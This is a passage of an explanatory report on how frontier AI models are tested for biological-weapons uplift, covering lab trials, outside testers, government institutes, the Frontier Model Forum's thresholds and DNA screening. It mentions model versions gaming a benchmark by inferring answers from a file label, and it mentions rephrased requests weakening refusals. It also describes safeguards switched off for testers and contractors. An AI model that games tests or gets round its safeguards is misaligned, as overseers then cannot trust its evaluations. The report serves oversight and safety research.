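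The Forum represents AI developers, including the three whose models the novices used. Hong and colleagues say that they consulted the funders, but that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure before the trial began, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. These steps protect well against a skewed result but less well against a suppressed one, because the advisory board had to authorize publication, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. The board did allow publication, but the result was fairly comfortable for the developers.

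### Two ways to read the result

Those who doubt that chatbots make much difference can point to the trial's main result. Novices with the best models of the time, without the usual filters, finished the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. This was a surprise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the virologists among them expected 40%.

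Those who are more worried look at the intermediate steps, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference.

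The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the results aren't independent. The steps within a task follow one another, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at each later step. The comparison among regular attenders also leaves out people who stopped attending, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias.

A modest benefit fits all of these results best. The trial makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from no effect to a doubling. The forecasters' reaction roughly matched this reading, with their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 falling from 0.3% to 0.2%.

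### Why a model can beat experts while its users gain little

Other researchers have found much larger gains in computer-based work. Scale Labs, SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, discusses this study alongside the Active Site trial. The fourfold gain on computer-based work and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory need not conflict, and several factors help explain the difference.

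More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have raised that rate by more than a factor of 1.8, even if everyone with AI had succeeded. A fourfold gain is possible only where the success rate without AI is 25% or lower.

Benchmark questions also leave out much of the difficult work, because an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right words and taken a useful photograph. At the bench, the novice has to do all of that. More than two-thirds of the virology test's questions include an image, yet 40% of the novices with AI never uploaded one. In the on-screen study, too, novices with a model did worse than the model did alone, so some of its ability was lost in the conversation. But heavy users in the Active Site trial did no better at cell culture than light users, so more prompting isn't enough. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful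 than any single chatbot, perhaps because some techniques are easier to show than to describe.

Models also give wrong advice. A model that scores 43.8% still fails more than half of the questions, even though that is far better than 22.1%. Errors also add up over a long procedure. If a task takes ten decisions and the model is right about each one 90% of the time, a novice who follows all of its advice will finish without a mistake only 35% of the time. Someone with enough experience to catch half of the errors will finish without one 60% of the time, so the same model would be far more useful to them.

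Cloning looks like an example of this. It was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. It required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and Hong and colleagues found that they often made mistakes in doing so. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

This explanation is also the clearest reason to expect a different result today. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the trial's transcripts. It identifies the bad advice from 2025 and reports that models from 2026 are more accurate. In one example, a newer model recommends the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one got both wrong. No new novices took part, so the analysis shows that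 one obstacle has become smaller, but not how many more people would now succeed. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

### What a better trial would look like

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial with newer models, and the METR researcher who worked on it would like to see one about every six months. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and few people can run one well. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

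A repeat with the same design could easily give another unclear result. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 10%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard procedure with bacteria. The researchers could watch closely how each person used the AI, but a group that small can't give a reliable estimate of uplift.

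Experienced participants would help with this and with finding out who benefits, and Active Site has suggested PhD students. If half of the experienced participants succeeded without AI, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 70%. A good design would recruit complete novices, biology graduates and working scientists, and give AI to a random half of each. Everyone would also answer benchmark questions about the tasks, using the tools they had in the trial, so that researchers could see whether high scores predict success in the lab. Someone would check the models' advice at every step while the trial was running, rather than a year later.

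Developers could also make their tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Most other benchmarks use tidy images selected for scientific papers. Using raw data is an inexpensive improvement, though the benchmark still doesn't test a person doing the lab work.

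AI might help trained scientists most, and they are also closer to being able to carry out an attack. That is the best argument for studying them next, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. Trials with experts would also be harder to run than Active Site's, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. A harmless task difficult enough to challenge an expert may also be closer to something dangerous, so the trial would need stricter oversight.

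## Testing a model before release: contract firms and government institutes

Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year. A developer about to release a model can't wait that long, so outside testers use quicker methods and may have only a week. The developer then reports the results in a *system card*, a safety document published with the model. At the White House in July 2023, AI companies made a set of public commitments that included outside testing. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* quotes the commitment to allow "internal and external security testing", with biosecurity among the risks to cover.

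### From commission to system card

A developer first decides whether to pay a firm to write questions, hire experts to grade answers or play the attacker, or ask an outside group for a full assessment. How much outsiders see of the model depends heavily on the job. A firm that only writes questions may never use the model, so its name in a system card doesn't mean that it vouches for the result.

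The two sides then agree on access, and the main issue is which safeguards to remove. Most chatbots are protected both by *classifiers*, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, and by the model's own training to refuse them. Turning off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, so testers who want to know everything a model can do need a *helpful-only* version, which has neither safeguard. The nonprofit SecureBio says in its published principles for assessing models that it asks for both a version without safeguards and one as close as possible to the product the public will get. Testing the first shows what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed, and testing the second shows how well they work.

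Under the agreement, SecureBio also shows developers its reports in advance so that they can mark confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. A developer could train a model on the test questions, so SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and gives developers overall scores instead of results for each question.

Testers then run question sets, probe the model by hand or organise an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The recruitment companies Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded their plans. The institute found no such trial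 at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

With nine people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only very large effects. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference must be at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would have to outscore roughly 92% of the people without it.

The developer makes the final decisions, including whether a model needs new tests at all. Under Anthropic's rules in 2025, a model needed new tests if it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. The company compared capability by effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training, and set the threshold at a fourfold increase. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition,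 so the company ran only voluntary automated tests.

### Who has tested for whom

| Outside body | Developer | Biological work |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | OpenAI | Assessed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before release |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Helped build tests for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Deloitte | Anthropic | Graded the 2025 uplift trial and helped build virology tasks |
| Signature Science | Anthropic | Helped build the same virology tasks |
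| Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | Helped write 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tested GPT-5.5 and red-teamed Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| LatchBio | xAI | Tested how well Grok 4.6 separates hazardous from routine work |

The contract firms mostly supply parts of a test. Signature Science, an American scientific contractor, worked with Deloitte and SecureBio on long tasks that require a model to plan a complex process from start to finish, according to *SecureBio*, an entry in a public set of notes on the Mythos Preview card. Gryphon's questions are still in use two years after Deloitte absorbed the firm, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that they may now be too easy to be informative.

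OpenAI now also gets unpublished laboratory data from biology companies and academics. A model can't have memorised results that nobody has published, so these data are a good test of whether it can predict something new. The suppliers don't assess the model, and SecureBio is the only outside evaluator that OpenAI names in the biology section of the Astra card.

Google DeepMind also cites SecureBio's tests, but it has relied more heavily than its rivals on automatically graded questions. Epoch AI calculated that such benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. It also found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the published benchmark results, because developers gave too little detail about their other tests, including those closest to a real attack.

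### What the government institutes add

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards institute NIST. Neither can legally require developers to hand over an unreleased model, so both depend on voluntary agreements. Their advantage over contract firms is that they can work with officials who know classified information about weapons.

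Both began as AI safety institutes and changed their names in 2025. In February, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department also dropped "Safety" and described the center as industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Both governments kept biological weapons within the institutes' remit, so the changes affected biology less than some other subjects.

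Anthropic lists red-teaming with CAISI, the American center, among its weapons tests for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The UK institute's work on Opus 4.5 appears in a different chapter from the weapons tests, and Anthropic credits the institute with testing Claude Opus 5's cyber abilities. The UK institute may also have studied biology in these models and reported the results privately.

CAISI's published finding on GPT-5.5 shows how little a reader may learn from a government test. According to OpenAI, CAISI had access to a version close to the one planned for launch and another that refused less often. CAISI and other parts of the US government examined whether these versions could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no "broad increase" in such capabilities over a helpful-only GPT-5. That is mildly reassuring about the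 pace of progress, but it doesn't show how much the model helps experts compared with having no AI. Finding no "broad" increase also doesn't rule out a gain in one narrow area, and outsiders can't tell which areas CAISI covered.

Voluntary arrangements can still give a government influence over a release. OpenAI showed US officials what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch in June 2026. At their request, the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company linked the arrangement to a planned executive order on cyber risks, so biology was probably not the main reason for it.

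### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio and OpenAI both published accounts of the GPT-5.5 assessment, so a reader can compare the tester's report with the developer's summary.

OpenAI gave SecureBio two checkpoints, or unfinished versions, of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI turned off the biological content filters but left the learned refusals in place. CAISI had a version with fewer refusals, so its access to the same model was better in at least one respect.

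The team ran four question sets on the later checkpoint. The model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on practical molecular biology, and 64.7% on a set about especially worrying human pathogens. It outscored every expert who had taken any of those three. On World Class Bio, which tests very rare knowledge, it scored 53.2%.

Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that closely matched a real, still unpublished study. In another, it misread a paper and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out.

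Refusals made the results harder to interpret. They were so common on a protein-design test that SecureBio could conclude little from it, and two of the scientists had trouble testing the model's knowledge of their own specialities.

Much of OpenAI's summary is faithful. OpenAI repeated that the model had outscored the human experts and that SecureBio had not systematically tested *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards). It kept SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It also disclosed that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests.

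But the two accounts differ on the safeguards. SecureBio called the model's tendency to steer risky questions towards safer answers "consistent with" earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4, while OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. OpenAI's summary also doesn't include SecureBio's findings that the wording of a request could weaken a refusal and that some refusals still contained part of the answer.

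SecureBio's numerical test of refusals doesn't support "stronger" either. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its classifiers on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion. OpenAI may have been working from an earlier draft or from private discussions with the testers, and the difference doesn't prove that it slanted the findings. Still, someone who read only the system card would get a better impression of the safeguards than SecureBio's report justifies.

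Developers sometimes describe the findings more strongly than the testers do. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol could give "substantial uplift to some actors", while SecureBio's own summary used the milder phrase "meaningful expert uplift". After the model's limited release, SecureBio also tested its safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best performers refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work doesn't include this result, presumably because the test came later, so it was useful that SecureBio publishes its own reports.

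A model can also rank first with a modest score. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave AI agents 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, along with routine ones. *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), by Grok's developer, xAI, reports that Grok 4.6 was the best model at refusing the hazardous tasks while still completing the routine ones. It refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks.

### How developers have classified their models

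OpenAI and Anthropic each have two main levels for biological risk. OpenAI's High level covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do the full engineering work without a human.

Anthropic's levels are similar. *CB Threat Models*, from the same public notes, defines CB-1 as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and using weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and use such a weapon.

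| Date | Model | Biological classification |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | No new tests required |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably reached |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | High, not Critical |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
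| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical |

The lower levels no longer apply only to the most powerful models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) announced the first High classification for the company's Instant line. OpenAI also put GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it built for biology, in the same category as its general models, even though Rosalind is better at useful biological work.

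A model's classification also depends partly on how refusals are counted. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 63.3% on Gryphon's 60 questions, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had taken from experts' answers. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, because a model that refuses may well know the answer, and the score rose to 90%. The percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so the difference comes from about 16 refusals. SecureBio usually leaves out refused questions, which would give about 86%. Either method puts Astra above the threshold, and OpenAI chose the more cautious one.

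After this correction, scores were above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level and on none of the four for Critical. OpenAI says it finds it hard to set thresholds for its new Critical tests, and it has changed its older ones. The threshold on a protein-binding test was 50% when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and OpenAI lowered it to 30% two months later. It raised the threshold on a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%. Every model scored far below the old and new thresholds on both tests, so the changes didn't affect any classification.

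OpenAI has since retired both tests, partly because some versions of Astra had inferred from a label in the protein-binding test's files that each problem had only one right answer.

Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 depended more on people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind that conclusion, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also argues that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because the people the model was compared with had an estimated two to ten times more resources.

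This matters more now that the leading models are past the lower level. Developers used to ask mainly whether AI could help a novice, and they had virology tests and laboratory trials to help answer that. The question for the upper levels is whether AI can replace or greatly strengthen an expert. The evidence on this comes from a few specialists' opinions and prediction tasks only loosely related to weapons.

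### Paid testers, short access and private results

Payment from a developer could bias the organization testing its model. SecureBio asks some developers to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It promises to disclose in every public report whether the developer paid, and it never accepts payment that depends on the results. These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a good result, but they don't remove the pressure on a tester who hopes to be given the developer's next model.

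Testers can reply that only the developer can give them an unreleased model, so the alternative to a compromised position is usually no access. An outside group can also see a company's private evidence and still disagree with the company in public. Anthropic publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, and it gave METR private material to help it review part of the February 2026 edition. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, though that section was about AI automating research, not biology.

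Giving testers only a short time with a model is harder to defend. A week is enough to run question sets but not to repeat an uplift trial, and the model may change afterwards. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Bio in April, but OpenAI later reported a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5. Leaving out refused questions would raise the April score only to about 56%, so the rest of the gap must come from changes to the model, the settings or the grading. A difference of a few points rarely matters unless a model is close to a threshold. Repeating the main tests on the released version, as SecureBio planned to do for GPT-5.5, is a sensible remedy.

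A better reason for secrecy is that some results are information hazards. SecureBio withholds hazardous details but says whether the omissions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know that the published part isn't misleading. They don't have that assurance when a company's system card describes a government test in only one or two sentences.

Giving more people models without safeguards also carries risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting at the company turned off both the blocking and the logging of contractors' dangerous requests. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also conceded that a malicious person could probably have obtained this access before April 2026. Outside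 testers need models without safeguards, but developers should check who those testers are and keep records of what they do.

Another weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can leave it out. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study risks such as the model acting on its own, but *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises the company for disclosing no outside assessment of the biological risk. The review proposes that, at a minimum, an outside group should see all the private evidence and ask questions about it, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports. That would be cheaper than a new round of tests and suit decisions that depend on expert judgement.

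In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout its development, which could solve the problem of short access. Their value for biology will depend on whether they include virologists, whether they can use helpful-only versions, and whether they can publish disagreements with the company without its permission.

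SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge gradually, with no single clear threshold, and that governments should be able to assess it before a release forces a decision. Evaluators who arrive in the last week before a launch would be too late to provide that assessment.

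## Agreeing on danger thresholds among developers: the Frontier Model Forum

A test result can delay a release only if someone has decided in advance what result would be too dangerous. Each developer decides this for itself, and six of them exchange information on it through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* page describes it as a nonprofit that is funded by members' fees, does no lobbying and has a board of members' representatives. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million, and four of the six board members have policy or public-affairs titles.

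To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup is a member. The Chinese developers of open-weight models are not members either, so any agreement the Forum reaches covers only part of the industry.

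The Forum's issue briefs on biology come out of regular meetings between members' specialists and outside scientists. Experts review the material for information hazards before publication, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. The briefs don't name the outside scientists, so readers can't tell how far a stated consensus extends beyond the companies.

### Naming the tests and deciding what to publish

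The first brief, from December 2024, gives developers a common way to label their tests. The Frontier Model Forum sorts tests by method (benchmarks, red-team exercises, and controlled studies such as uplift trials) and by subject. The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out steps without a person. A developer that sorts its tests this way can see what it has left out. The Forum's list of 18 public sources on such tests shows a gap in controlled studies, which only six sources included, while 12 used benchmarks.

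The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends how widely to share different details of an evaluation. The Forum wants the public to see the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, a harmless sample question, the main results and the study's limitations. It wants detailed threat models and methods shared only with trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific weaknesses in a model should be shared only with people who need to know about them, at least until the developer has fixed them.

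How much a developer publishes can also depend on its findings. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model can't do something, so that outsiders can check the claim. This makes sense, but outsiders would most need to see the detailed methods of uplift studies, which the Forum wants shared only with trusted groups or kept entirely private.

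### The core threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety frameworks in which Forum members set their capability thresholds. The members define the core threshold in slightly different ways, but they share the idea that a model reaches it if it can "significantly" help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

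When a model crosses this threshold, the developer is expected to assess it further or add safeguards. Crossing it doesn't bar a release, since information alone doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or materials. In May 2025 the members' versions of the threshold differed in whom they covered and what they compared the model with. Several applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

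| Company | Who gets help | What the help lets them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | Cause a mass-casualty event | Not given |
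| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex biological and chemical work | Resources available now |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not given |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |

Suppose a developer gives 200 novices a harmless proxy task for producing a pathogen. Of the 100 who have only today's internet, 20 succeed, compared with 35 of the 100 who also have the new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.75, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even though the participants are suitable and the comparison is fair, whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how much uplift is "significant", which the Forum doesn't define.

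The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose only 14 in 100 would have succeeded with the online resources of 2023, and 10 in 100 with the tools of 2021. The factor is then 2.5 by Anthropic's comparison and 3.5 by OpenAI's. The Forum sees an advantage in a fixed baseline year, because with a moving baseline each new model can seem to add little even as the total help grows. But a fixed year becomes less realistic over time, and it is hard to use in a trial because nobody can give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

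The Forum advises against using a single study to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. It lists five abilities to look for: expert-level reasoning about threats, help with acquiring materials, help with design and troubleshooting, help with release, and independent biological research. If the developer in this example also found strong results on most of these, it would have good reason to treat the threshold as crossed. It would have to use its own judgement if the study were its only evidence, and two members could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

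### Safeguards and agents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists what a developer can do once a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, along with the limitations of each option. A developer can remove dangerous knowledge from the model, train it to refuse, monitor its use, restrict access or help outside defenders.

The Forum also lists which safeguards its members had included in their frameworks. All six mentioned refusal training and automatic monitoring of users' prompts and models' answers. Only some mentioned filtering the training data, custom-trained classifiers or releasing a model in stages. The Forum still counted checks on users' identities as experimental. It says the list isn't prescriptive and doesn't recommend any combination of safeguards.

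In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* addressed the combination of agents and biological tools that Lee and colleagues had tested at RAND. The Forum asks developers to evaluate the two together, including whether an agent could reproduce a tool that its makers have restricted. It also says that monitoring designed for chatbots isn't enough, because the warning signs may be spread over many tool calls and pieces of code. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review.

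These requests are sensible but weakly worded. The Forum says some developers "may be well-positioned" to evaluate the risks, which does not commit anyone to doing so.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founding companies also pay for new tests through the AI Safety Fund, which they and four philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The Forum describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, says the 11 were chosen from over 100 proposals.

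About four of the 11 projects concern biology, judging by their titles and the organizations behind them. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting protein-based threats, Faculty AI on automated red-teaming, SecureBio on tests for AI agents and FutureHouse on benchmarks for experimental design. The average grant was about $470,000. That would pay for a benchmark like the virology test but only a quarter of a laboratory trial like Active Site's, by METR's estimates.

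The fund had already supported the virology test and the bacterial benchmark framework that Ackerman and colleagues described. Nemesys Insights, one of the firms behind the framework, wrote about 1,000 prompts arranged by the stages of an attack, so that a developer can see where a model would help an attacker most and put safeguards there first. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that the dataset would be released after an information-hazard review. In its annual report that December, the Forum still described the dataset as forthcoming.

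The Meridian Institute managed the fund until the Forum took over, after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. An association of AI developers therefore now manages grants for tests of its own members' models, which is a conflict of interest. The virology test is somewhat reassuring, because it showed members' models outscoring human experts.

### Sharing information with competitors

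In March 2025 the members agreed to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists as weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous abilities, including biological ones. For example, a company that discovered a new jailbreak could warn the others before anyone tried it on their models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on risky biological prompts, and it plans to try sharing with non-member companies. The paper gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly members share.

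American antitrust law limits how far developers can coordinate. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and a joint decision to delay a dangerous model could look like one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share.

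According to Just Security, Meserole also said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a biosecurity concern as well as a commercial one because a distilled copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance. Just Security reports that RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank, recommended that the agencies address collaboration on AI security risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for "safe harbors", kinds of cooperation that the agencies would promise not to challenge.

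The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* asks the agencies to restore a general safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, which would probably not cover the Forum's six members.

New federal guidance also wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state law. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026) describes a joint comment to the agencies from the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia, who can bring their own cases. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further than guidance by protecting good-faith cooperation on listed risks, including biological weapons. It would also cover coordinated delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first.

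The Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle to cooperation, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill. Their argument is convincing for agreements to delay products jointly. It explains much less well why the Forum's core threshold leaves "significant" undefined, since developers could agree on how to measure "significant" uplift without holding back a product.

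### Should members write their own standard?

The obvious criticism of the Forum is that its members write the standard by which the public judges them, and the Forum has announced no penalty for a member that ignores it. Around its launch, the Forum promised on its *Our purpose* page to have an Advisory Board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but its current governance page mentions only the board of members' representatives.

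The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that private companies lack the national-security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks. It expects that voluntary sharing with the government will not be enough as companies come to have more to lose from openness.

The case for the Forum is that only developers have the information needed to set useful thresholds. Even the Center for a New American Security agrees that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. The Forum calls a shared understanding of tests a "key first step". A law that required action at "significant uplift" would be hard to enforce without agreement on what to measure.

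Developers don't know everything they need to know, so the argument about information is only partly right. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says developers need biological threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards. That is a reason to involve governments in setting the thresholds rather than only inform them afterwards.

The members' frameworks offer some support to both sides. All six had a version of the core threshold by May 2025, and Anthropic's CB-1 level in 2026 is still close to it. But the Forum took the threshold from frameworks its members had already published, so the similarity doesn't show that the brief changed what anyone did.

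Reporting is a better test of the Forum's influence, because the Forum's advice on it came before the companies' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published that spring. Each included useful details that the others left out. These three founding companies of the Forum were not yet reporting in the same way, but they had had at most a few months to act on its March brief.

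Developers also agree least on how much help for experts is too much, which is where they now need agreement most. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled attackers, and its *Publications* page lists no newer brief on biological thresholds.

Legislation could add the missing penalty but still let the companies set the standard. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a bill that Illinois passed in 2026 provides for audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A draft federal bill would also have auditors judge whether the developer's measures are adequate. Without that second check, a developer could pass its audit by defining "significant" so that no model would ever reach the threshold.

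## Screening DNA orders: IGSC, IBBIS and SecureDNA

Checks on DNA orders can help where a developer's safeguards don't, such as when someone uses an open-weight model or a model from a company that has made no safety commitments. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and laboratories get most of their synthetic DNA from commercial providers. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls synthesis a "choke point" in AI-assisted protein engineering.

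A beginner with excellent instructions and an expert with a design tool both need physical DNA or RNA. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, claims in a 2026 funding appeal that almost every way of engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Someone who takes an existing pathogen from nature or a laboratory doesn't need to order any, so screening does more against the threats that AI might add than against older ones.

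Providers began to take the problem seriously after 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Five large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. By 2022 it had 23 members, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American nonprofit that brings together researchers and companies.

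### From order to decision

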